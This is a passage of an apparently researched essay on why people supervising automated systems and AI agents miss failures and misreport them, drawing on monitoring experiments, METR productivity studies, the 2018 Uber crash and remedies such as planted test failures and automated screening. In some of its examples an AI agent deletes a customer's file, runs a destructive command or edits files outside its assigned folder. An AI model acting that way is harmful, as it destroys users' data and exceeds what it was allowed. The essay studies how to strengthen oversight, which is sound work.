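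The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. Participants gave higher ratings on tasks where they spent longer, or ran the code more often, than was usual for them. But people who gave higher ratings overall had not reliably spent longer or run the code more than people who gave lower ones. Suppose one developer rates her last two reviews 5 and 4, and another rates his 3 and 2. Her 4 may well deserve a second look because it is low for her, but it doesn't show that she was more careful on that review than he was on the one he rated 3.

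Even the comparison within a person may make the ratings look more accurate than they are. Participants gave their ratings after finishing, and finding a defect is a good reason to think you have been thorough. Someone who read the code with equal care twice but noticed a defect only once might rate the successful attempt higher. The same difficulty came up with people who reported more mind wandering after missing a target.

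### Rated and measured situation awareness

Researchers can assess situation awareness by asking people factual questions about the situation or by having them rate their own awareness. Endsley compared the results of the two methods in a 2020 meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*, and concluded that they diverge.

Supervisors' ratings of their own awareness can be misleading because people can't account for what they haven't noticed. A pilot who hasn't noticed that the autopilot changed mode rates only how well they understand the things they know about. A pilot who has noticed the change but doesn't understand it may give a lower rating, despite knowing more.

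The nuclear operators in Jamieson and Skraaning's simulator showed the opposite mismatch. With more automation, they reported more difficulty staying involved, but their measured awareness went up. Self-ratings can be too low as well as too high, so researchers can't correct them by marking every rating down.

Factual questions also have problems. Researchers can ask about facts that don't matter to the task, and the link between measured awareness and performance may be weaker than it has sometimes appeared. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) criticised a synthesis by Endsley (2019) for selecting results by their statistical significance. In a study of 30 people, a correlation has to be about 0.36 or more to count as significant, so averaging only the significant positive results from such studies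 gives at least that figure, even if the true correlation is 0.2.

That criticism concerns how well measured awareness predicts performance, not whether it agrees with people's ratings. But it implies that a gap between measured awareness and those ratings doesn't necessarily show how badly a supervisor will perform.

### Workload and trust ratings

Companies often ask supervisors how demanding their work is, partly to learn whether they can do it properly. A high rating can be a useful warning. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that when people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, their situation awareness fell by about 20% as their workload rose. In Griffiths and colleagues' study, air traffic students were also less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload was above their own average.

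But higher workload can also accompany better monitoring. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study found it considerably more demanding to review an agent's requests with a full log than with a short description, but they refused more of the harmful requests when they had the full log. If a company chose the display that reviewers said was less work, it would choose the one with which they refused fewer harmful requests.

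A low workload rating is just as ambiguous, since it may come from a supervisor whose display makes problems easy to see or from one who has stopped looking for them. People found the more reliable of two autopilots less demanding to watch, but there was no detectable difference in how often their minds wandered. If supervisors report less work after a company introduces a monitoring tool, the company still has to find out which problems they are catching.

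Stated trust is also an unreliable guide to how much people rely on a machine. The students in Skitka's flight simulation underestimated the aid's accuracy but followed most of its wrong instructions. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning said afterwards that such a warning was not enough reason to do so. They may have known the right procedure and failed to notice that they hadn't followed it.

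Trust predicts some behaviour, as it did with Shaw and Nave's chatbot, but in Manzey and colleagues' experiment trust fell and recovered while checking changed little. A trust survey may therefore help identify people likely to rely on a system too much, but a supervisor who says "I don't really trust it" may still be approving everything.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

People also misjudge how AI affects their work when no one has planted an error. A trial run in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is often cited as evidence of this. It measured how well people judged their own speed, not whether they noticed errors, and someone can misjudge their speed but still be good at noticing errors.

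*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best tools at the time.

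The developers forecast that AI would cut task time by 24%, and after the study they estimated a 20% cut. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the time the tasks actually took, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about the difference AI made. Economists and machine-learning experts who had read a description of the study did worse, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%.

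The measured times were also self-reports. Developers recorded how long they had spent on each task, and the researchers used screen recordings to examine part of the work. The trial therefore compares the developers' reports on many single tasks, which the researchers could add up, with the same developers' general impression at the end, which was wrong.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis, found that the slowdown is less certain than the headline figure suggests. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from roughly 2% to 39% longer. With a method designed for small samples, it ran from 0.2% shorter to 41.6% longer, which just includes no effect. The evidence that developers misjudged the effect is stronger, because both intervals are far from the 20% saving they thought they had made.

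Tools have improved since then, and METR has tried to repeat the measurement in a second experiment, which began in August 2025. It paid 57 developers to work on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the others (15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include no effect.

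METR doesn't consider these estimates reliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore probably missed the work on which AI helped most. Developers who ran an agent while doing something else also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but the new experiment can't show whether developers had become better at judging the size of the speed-up.

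In a separate survey between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. Two of the value questions were meant to be roughly equivalent, but people answered them noticeably differently.

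Nobody knows how accurate these answers are without measuring the same people's work. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or they may have overcorrected. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that has compared survey answers with a field experiment on the same people, so it is too early to say how common such a large gap is.

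### Why does poor monitoring feel like good monitoring?

Some supervisors know when they are monitoring poorly. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said that accepting work without evaluating it was a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others realized only afterwards that they hadn't checked well enough, including one who found that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. The explanations below concern people who sincerely believe they have checked well enough, not those who know they haven't but say they have.

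One cause is that nothing alerts supervisors when they miss an error. Suppose a participant in the programming experiment fixed both visible failures and one of the two silent defects. They would know of only three of the four faults, so as far as they could tell, they had fixed everything. In ordinary work, the fourth may appear months later or to someone else. METR's developers had a similar problem because they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

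This can't be the whole explanation, because the programmers saw their results after the first round and were still almost as confident in the second. Perhaps they thought they had corrected their mistake, as some of them had.

Work that looks finished can also feel as though someone has already checked it. The agent's code was complete, ran without errors and passed the automatic checks. One participant ran the tests and the required checks and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." The researchers had said in advance that passing didn't guarantee correctness. But the experiment didn't vary how polished the code looked, so it doesn't establish that the polish made people confident. To test that, researchers could put the same defect into a tidy program and a clumsy one and see whether people's confidence differs more than their rate of finding the defect.

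There is better evidence for a third cause, that people mistake effort for coverage. Suppose someone tests the billing code ten times with different approved and cancelled charges. All ten answers are correct because the code handles those charges properly. One test with a refund would have exposed the defect, but ten tests feel more thorough than one. Two findings are consistent with this explanation. In the table of failures, 23 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts got no further than general checking, and thoroughness ratings rose when people spent longer or ran the code more often than usual.

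Relying on how work feels may lead to the opposite mistake when people judge speed. Some of METR's developers said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have remembered the easier work as quicker. Becker and colleagues found only unclear evidence that developers accepted slower work because it was easier, and they didn't test whether ease had distorted the estimates. Expectations may also have influenced the estimates. The developers predicted a time saving of 24% and later remembered one of 20%, much as people in the placebo experiments believed that a nonexistent AI had improved their performance.

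## Why do supervisors' reports differ from what happened?

Supervisors who are wrongly confident that they checked an agent's work will say in good faith that it was fine. Misplaced confidence is only one reason why a report can be wrong. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's file while tidying a folder, and the developer supervising it writes that evening that there were no problems. This could have happened in four ways:

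- She never noticed the deletion.
- She noticed it, but now remembers the agent deleting a temporary file.
- She remembers it correctly, but she restored the file within a minute and doesn't think it counts as a problem.
- She knows it was a problem and leaves it out.

Her manager reads the same sentence in all four cases. A better display might have helped in the first case and a clearer definition of "problem" in the third, but neither would have helped much in the fourth.

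### Missed and misremembered events

Supervisors can't report problems they didn't notice, so even an honest report can leave out most of what went wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers never recognised 39 of the 71 silent defects, so completely honest reports would still have omitted them.

People can also remember what they expected to see instead of what was there, as the three engineering students did when they recalled a normal nitrogen flow. They answered immediately, but a supervisor who writes a report hours later has had more time to forget and to hear other people's versions of what happened.

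Learning how an incident ended can change how people remember it. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once we know what happened, that we would have predicted it. In 1981, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 75 physicians a case history with four possible diagnoses. One group estimated how likely each diagnosis was. The others learned that one diagnosis was correct and estimated the probability they would have given it without knowing. When that diagnosis was one of the less likely ones, they gave it a much higher probability than the first group did. Knowing the diagnosis probably makes the symptoms that point to it stand out, and it is hard to imagine not knowing it.

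In the same way, a developer who has just lost a database may sincerely remember doubting the command. An investigator could then conclude that the developer saw the danger and ignored it, when the developer never saw it.

### Events that seem not worth reporting

In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured 14% of the events in which Medicare patients came to harm. Hospital administrators said that staff would not have seen roughly six in ten of all the events as reportable. The remaining quarter were kinds of events that staff usually reported but hadn't this time.

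*Outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew at the time, affects what seems worth reporting. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. If supervisors judge themselves in the same way, the developer will report the deleted file if there was no backup and forget about it if there was, although her supervision was equally poor in both cases.

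People may also stop seeing something as a deviation after it has happened several times without harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a seal in a booster joint failed. Engineers had found heat damage to such seals after seven of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters they could examine. They recorded the damage but came to treat it as an acceptable risk as the shuttle kept returning safely. Similarly, a supervisor might be alarmed the first time an agent edits a file outside its assigned folder but not mention it the tenth time.

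### Reports that people withhold or alter

People who want to look diligent may say they checked more than they did. In 1999, Adams and colleagues reviewed studies that compared clinicians' reports of how often they followed guidelines with a more objective measure. The clinicians' own figures were higher in 87% of 37 comparisons, typically by 27 percentage points. Some may have been protecting their reputations, but others may have remembered what they usually did, or meant to do.

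*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) cites research in which some Tesla owners deliberately manipulated the steering wheel so that the car would register them as attentive. A record of behaviour is therefore a poor check on self-reports when supervisors know how to make the record look good.

Fear of blame gives people a stronger reason to keep quiet. Uber's self-driving division encouraged its test operators to report their own violations of company policy, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). But the company's policy was to dismiss operators who used a phone while operating a vehicle. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 offenders from videos taken inside the cars, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The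 operators' supervisors rarely looked at the videos, so an operator who confessed would have risked their job over something the company would probably never have discovered.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to monitor it and take over if necessary.

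The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her previous positions each time, so it couldn't predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, in case the alarm was false, and not to brake hard if the collision was by then unavoidable. It sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

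Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. This fits the video, which shows her looking down about six seconds before the impact and looking up again five seconds later. The dispute is about what she was looking at. She told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events. Her lawyers later gave a different account:

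| | What Vasquez told the NTSB | What the records show | What her lawyers said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own phone | In her purse | Her account streamed a television show throughout the trip | On the passenger seat, playing the show |
| Her work phone | On the passenger seat | No separate record described | On her right knee, showing work messages |
| Just before the crash | Using the tablet | No touches on the tablet for about 19 minutes | Looking at the work messages |

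A camera in the car had also filmed her taking a phone from a backpack before the trip and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of view. She looked down towards that spot for nearly 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB concluded that she had been watching her own phone.

Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, rejected this in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, arguing that prosecutors had withheld evidence that she wasn't watching the show, and that she was doing what Uber had told her to do. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, but the plea didn't establish which phone she was looking at.

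Her statement about the tablet could have more than one explanation. She may have misremembered, since she was used to glancing at the tablet and had used it earlier in the trip to log that the system had disengaged. She may also have altered her account to protect her job or avoid prosecution. If her lawyers are right, she may have considered reading work messages part of the job and not worth mentioning. But that wouldn't explain why she put the work phone on the passenger seat.

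Few supervisors leave such detailed records, and even these don't settle the question. The streaming record shows that the programme was playing, but not whether she was watching it. The camera recorded where she looked but didn't capture the phone. The tablet's log shows that she didn't touch it, though she could still have looked at it. Investigators also disagreed about when she looked up. The police put it at 0.5 seconds before the crash, according to *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018), and the NTSB put it at about one second.

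### What the NTSB said about Uber

The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. But it also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to deal with their complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

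Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two interfered with each other. In simulations by Volvo, which built the car, the factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. That person had logged events and could have noticed a hazard or a colleague who wasn't watching the road.

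According to Uber's records, Vasquez had never been reprimanded or reported by a colleague, and she had earned a performance award in late 2017. But the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at the videos of her driving, so her clean record was weak evidence of how well she monitored the road. Uber also kept no record of checks that found nothing wrong, so we know that it caught 18 operators using phones but not how many it checked.

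Vasquez's longest glance away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, about five times as long as the one before the crash. It came about 23 minutes earlier, on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. If Herzberg had crossed a minute later, neither glance would likely have appeared in a report. An operator who often glances away without harm may come to think of it as normal, although a single trip can't show whether Vasquez did.

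### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An Observer column quoted on the blog Memex applies it to the Uber operator and to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

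The crumple zone idea fits Tempe only partly. Vasquez had no control over the emergency braking or the decision to have one operator per car, but she could have watched the road. The NTSB's findings suggest that she and Uber were both at fault, so the idea doesn't excuse her entirely. The argument is stronger for a supervisor who had no realistic chance of catching the failure. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions that Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. If the changes come too fast to read properly, the senior engineer may take the blame for a fault caused mainly by the pace.

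Supervisors who expect this have a reason to hide their mistakes. Suppose an engineer approves a change without reading it, and a colleague happens to fix the fault before it does any harm. If admitting this costs the engineer R, and getting caught hiding it costs C, then a purely self-interested engineer will own up only if

q > R / C

where q is the chance of getting caught. If hiding the mistake is punished five times as severely as admitting it, the engineer should own up when q is above 20%. Now suppose the company blames engineers for the whole failure, including the pace of work, which doubles the cost of admitting it. If the penalty for hiding it stays the same, the threshold rises to 40%, and the company hears about fewer of its near misses. This is one argument for protecting people who report mistakes.

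Many people report mistakes even when doing so hurts them, out of conscience or because they want a dangerous fault fixed. The formula leaves out these motives. Elish's idea makes it plausible that misplaced blame discourages reporting, but it does not measure how often this happens.

### Disengagement reports

Totals can mislead even if every supervisor tells the truth, because someone has to decide which events to count. Companies testing self-driving cars in California have had to report each year how far the cars drove and how many disengagements there were, meaning times a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles says the test cars drove more than nine million miles in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026).

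Drivers take over for many reasons, so miles per disengagement is an unreliable way to rank companies. Nordhoff interviewed 103 Tesla owners, whose reasons included expecting the system to fail, having nervous passengers and enjoying driving. Some took over without knowing why. The owners were not professional test drivers, but a professional can also take over as a precaution, and the company then has to decide whether the precaution was necessary.

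Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles, and each company's drivers take control 100 times. One company reports the 50 takeovers in which the driver felt unsafe. The other reruns every takeover in a simulator and reports only the five in which the car would have crashed. The first reports a disengagement every 2,000 miles and the second every 20,000, so the second looks ten times as safe even though their cars and drivers are the same.

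A low count of disengagements may also mean that nobody was watching. A cautious driver who takes over early adds to the count, while one looking at a phone adds nothing until there is a crash. Vasquez's 23 glances at the console in the last three minutes of her trip would not have appeared in such a count.

California has since changed its rules. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes a draft that replaced the annual reports with reports of particular incidents, and the state approved new regulations in April 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists stalled vehicles and hard braking among the changes. A sensor can measure hard braking without relying on the driver to report what worried them. But a count of hard braking would miss a car that should have braked and didn't, as in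 Tempe.

### Hidden AI use and unchecked output

Office workers may give their employers a false picture of what an AI did by not saying they used one. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about this for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. According to HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?* (2025), 57% of employees admitted concealing how they used AI at work. The New Times reports that 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and that 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

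These percentages probably refer to people who use AI, not to all employees. HR Grapevine also reports that 58% of workers intentionally use AI at work, so if 57% of all workers were hiding their use, nearly every user would be hiding it. If the figure covers only users, about a third of all workers are hiding their use (0.57 × 0.58 = 0.33).

All of these figures are self-reports and could contain the errors they are meant to measure. People who hide their AI use from an employer may also hide it from a survey, and people who overrate their own checking won't say that they skipped it. The 56% can include only mistakes that people noticed. The concealment figure could also be too high, because someone who once didn't mention using AI in a conversation with their manager might count as concealing it. The survey also asked about AI use in general, and most respondents were probably not supervising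 an agent.

Few studies seem to have directly measured misreporting by people who supervise AI. Doing so requires both the supervisor's account and an independent record of what happened. Dissanayake and colleagues had both, and METR had a partial record, but neither tested whether people knowingly changed their accounts.

To test this, researchers could plant a harmless fault in an agent's work and ask half the supervisors to report to their manager and the other half to report anonymously to the researchers. Both groups should miss or misremember the fault about equally often, so if fewer people mentioned it to their manager, the difference would be a rough estimate of how many had withheld it.

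## What helps supervisors catch more failures?

Supervisors miss failures for different reasons, so a remedy for one cause may not help with another. Rest may help a tired supervisor, but not one who has learned to expect no failures or who believes a machine's wrong diagnosis. Some remedies also make people flag more actions overall, including safe ones, so catching more failures doesn't by itself show that people are monitoring better.

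### Planting extra targets

If supervisors miss failures because failures are rare, planting more of them may help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this idea on students looking for a "T" among "L" shapes. A "T" appeared in 10% of 250 regular displays, and the students got no feedback on these. One block also included 50 extra displays with feedback. Some students got the extra displays as a batch, half of them with a target. Others got them as "probes" scattered through the block, which always contained a target that the computer circled in red after the student answered. Both groups found more of the targets in the regular displays than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

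In a later experiment, 32 students looked for either a "T" or an "O" while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Probes raised the share of real targets the students found from 68.0% to 75.6%. Most of the improvement came from targets they would otherwise never have looked at.

The probes helped only with targets that resembled them. When all the probes contained the same letter, students found more of that letter but no more of the other letter. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that was more common in the probes, which may explain this result.

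Feedback doesn't seem to be essential. In the last experiment, probes without feedback helped students find the letter that most of the probes contained, probably because the probes made that letter seem more common. The researchers recommend feedback anyway, partly because students who got it found 75.1% of targets, while the others found 68.0%. This is weak evidence, because the gap between the groups was not reliably larger in the block with probes, so the feedback group may just have been better at the task.

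The students saw many probes. Adding 50 targets to 250 displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. At the same rate, a developer who handles 60 approval prompts a day would get 12 additional fake ones. Students who saw probes still missed about a quarter of the real targets. The researchers suspect that probes improve sensitivity (d′), but there were too few false alarms to calculate it.

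Several other remedies for the prevalence effect have failed. In experiments, the effect persisted when an eye tracker showed people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at, and when people had to wait before answering. Asking people to pick out the item most like a target removed the effect, but they then flagged something on every display. When they had to decide whether that item really was a target, the effect returned.

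### Pledges and reminders

Appealing to people's motivation is cheaper. Kunar and colleagues reduced misses by giving false feedback about missed cancers, but this also increased false alarms, and a company that copied the method would have to lie to its staff. Volunteers told they were doing badly also rated their own effort and motivation lower than those told they were doing well.

Kunar and colleagues tried two more honest methods as well. Targets appeared in 4% of displays, and each group had 20 volunteers with no training in reading mammograms:

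| Before the search, volunteers | Target | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed a pledge to search as well as they could | Letter "T" | Fewer | No detectable change |
| Signed the same pledge | Cancer in a mammogram | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Read a passage stressing the importance of finding cancers | Cancer in a mammogram | Fewer | No detectable change |

Kunar and colleagues suggest that the pledge made no difference with mammograms because people looking for cancer were already motivated. But the passage then increased that motivation, so there must have been room for more. The passage may also have worked because it said that nearly 8 in 1,000 mammograms show cancer, while the neutral version read by the comparison group gave no such rate. A reminder is easy to give and seems worth trying, but these volunteers read it once, just before searching,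 and supervisors who saw the same reminder every morning might soon stop reading it.

### When reviewers recognise the tests

Airports already plant fake threats in screeners' real work. A technology called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1 to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener flags a bag, the system immediately shows whether the scan contained a planted image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores are too low.

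It is harder to tell whether this helps screeners catch real weapons, partly because the performance data are classified. The probe-trial researchers cite a finding that detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that did not, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

There is better evidence that screeners' scores on the planted images measure a real ability. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at one European airport. The scores predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

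Planted failures are less useful if people can tell that they are fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images and judged 34% of them unrealistic in some way. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where nobody would hide it. Screeners found 65% of images unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag. They would probably notice fewer of these flaws at work, because in the study the researchers had spent an hour explaining what to look for, and the screeners could ask the computer to mark the planted item.

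If supervisors recognise some of the tests, their scores will be too high. For example, a supervisor who catches 60% of realistic failures but recognises a third of the tests because they look fake will score about 73%.

Recognisable tests could also teach people to look for the wrong thing. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners might search for signs of a fake image instead of weapons. They didn't measure this, but it would fit the way probes drew students' eyes to similar shapes. If a company tested its developers only with commands that erase a whole disk, the developers might become very good at spotting those commands but no better at noticing that an agent had replaced a state file.

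### Breaks, rotation and manual control

In Mackworth's clock test, a half-hour break restored observers' performance. But if supervisors rested for half an hour after every half hour of watching, a company would need two people for each post. Shorter breaks would require fewer people, though Mackworth's result doesn't show how short a break can be and still work. Breaks are also unlikely to help much with misses caused by the rarity of failures, because they don't make failures more common.

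At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed positions about every 20 minutes. Rotation suits baggage screening because each bag is a separate case, so someone who has just arrived is at no disadvantage. But a supervisor may need to know an agent's earlier actions to understand its current one. If a colleague had taken over from Alexey Grigorev just before the agent ran `terraform destroy`, they would not have known that there was an old archive. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both enforced breaks and rotation for people who oversee agents, but they did not test either. If a company rotates its supervisors, it is probably safer to do so between tasks than in the middle of one.

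Returning to manual control has more direct support. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used a flight simulation in which a computer monitored the engine gauges while people did other tasks. Some participants monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. After the computer took over again, they caught more of its failures than participants for whom the gauges had been automated throughout.

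Supervisors go without the automation's help during those ten minutes, which could be a considerable loss if the machine does the job better than a person. The equivalent for someone supervising a coding agent is also unclear. The people in the simulation practised on the same gauges they would later monitor. Writing a feature by hand every week might slow the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge, but writing code is a different task from checking an agent's commands.

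### Reducing automation bias

People who have already made their own decision have something to compare with a machine's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making people think before relying on an AI. Some people had to decide before seeing its recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Across the three methods combined, people relied less on wrong recommendations than when they were simply shown a recommendation and an explanation. But people tended to dislike the methods that worked best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Because the main comparison combined the three methods, it doesn't show how much deciding first contributed.

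De Jong and colleagues took a related approach in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). They gave people only part of an AI's explanation and found that this too could reduce overreliance. People had to work out the rest themselves, but they didn't have to make a complete judgement first.

Deciding first can also make people stubborn, as it may have done with the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study. It takes time, too. A developer might reasonably write down which resources a command should delete before reading the agent's account of it, but doing this every time the agent opened a file would be impractical.

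Another approach is to let people see the machine fail during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), where 24 people ran a simulated process with help from a system that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked the system's advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. With so few people, the experiment is better evidence about how thoroughly people check advice than about how often they accept wrong diagnoses. A company could build such training from its own past incidents at little cost. The results with probes suggest that the training should include different kinds of failure, since practice with one kind may not help with another.

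Accountability also helps people catch a machine's errors. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a simulated flight task missed fewer problems the automation failed to flag (omission errors) and followed its wrong advice less often (commission errors) when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

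Holding supervisors accountable for accuracy could backfire when failures are rare, because a supervisor who approves everything can be right almost every time. An employer would need to count missed failures separately from safe actions the supervisor blocked, and give missed failures more weight if they do more damage. Accountability also gives people a reason to hide mistakes. Uber's test operators, for example, risked losing their jobs if they admitted one.

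### Why a warning or a second reviewer may add little

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested whether it helps to train people about automation bias or to have a second person watch with them. Two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation hadn't announced (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

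The difference between the two errors makes sense because a person who has heard about automation bias may remember to question a machine's instruction, but nothing on the screen reminds them to look for a problem the machine fails to report. A general warning is therefore least useful when an agent has done something harmful without mentioning it.

A second reviewer can help a great deal if both people check carefully and their misses are independent. Two people who each catch 60% of failures would together catch 84%. But people who know that someone else is checking may check less. If each catches only 37%, together they catch about 60%, which one careful reviewer could catch alone at half the cost. Reviewers may also miss the same failures, because an error that looks plausible to one will often look plausible to the other. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently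 flags 5% of safe actions and one flag is enough to stop the agent, nearly 10% of safe actions will be stopped.

When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to a hiring system, they found that two people were formally responsible for overseeing it, which created a risk that each would leave the job to the other. Clearly dividing the work might help. For instance, one person could check what an agent deleted and the other could check who can access the new files.

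Having two people search for the same rare targets has reduced the prevalence effect in some laboratory experiments but not in others. A second reviewer is more likely to help if they work separately and don't see the first reviewer's answer.

### Fewer human decisions

A company can ask people supervising AI agents to make fewer decisions and give them more information about each one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting limits within which an agent may act freely, grouping related changes for review, and requiring explicit verification before actions with serious consequences.

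The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives a rough idea of when reviewing fewer requests with the full log would stop more harmful ones. People refused 67.5% of harmful requests with the full log and 45% with short descriptions, but the full log raised the typical time per decision from 16.3 to 38.6 seconds. In the time it takes to review 100 requests from short descriptions, a supervisor could review about 42 with the full log. If the company picked those 42 at random and let the rest through, the supervisor would stop only 28% of the harmful requests. To match the 45% stopped with short descriptions, the 42 would have to include at least two-thirds of the harmful requests.

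Giving supervisors fewer decisions therefore makes sense only if the company can predict which actions need a person's attention. This is fairly easy for some actions, such as deleting a live database, but much harder when the danger comes from a combination of steps that each look harmless. Supervisors may not be good at choosing which actions to review, either. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules for their agent saw fewer prompts but let more harmful actions through.

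Supervisors would probably miss more in real work than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did, because harmful requests are rarer there. Selecting well which actions supervisors see would reduce this problem, because a larger share of those actions would be harmful.

### Automated screening

The alternative is to let software screen routine actions. The main argument is that software can check every action without getting tired, and Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Some checks require almost no judgement. A rule that blocks the deletion of live databases would work no matter how sensible the agent's explanation sounded.

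However, when software blocks some harmful actions before a person reviews the rest, the person may do even worse at catching those that get through. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the software blocks 89 of the harmful ones. The remaining 11 are mixed in with 9,900 safe actions, so a person who reviews everything that passes will see one harmful action in about 900 instead of one in 100. Those 11 are also likely to be harder to recognise. If the person trusts the software, they may assume that any action it didn't block is safe, which is how omission errors happen.

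It might seem better to have a person review only what the software blocks. Suppose it also blocks 1% of safe actions, or 99 of them. The person now has 188 actions to review, nearly half of them harmful, and at 38.6 seconds each this takes about two hours. Reviewing all 10,000 from short descriptions would take about 45 hours. But if the person does as well as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with the full log, the results are mixed:

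| | Software alone | Person can overrule the software |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped, out of 100 | 89 | about 60 |
| Safe actions stopped, out of 9,900 | 99 | about 12 |

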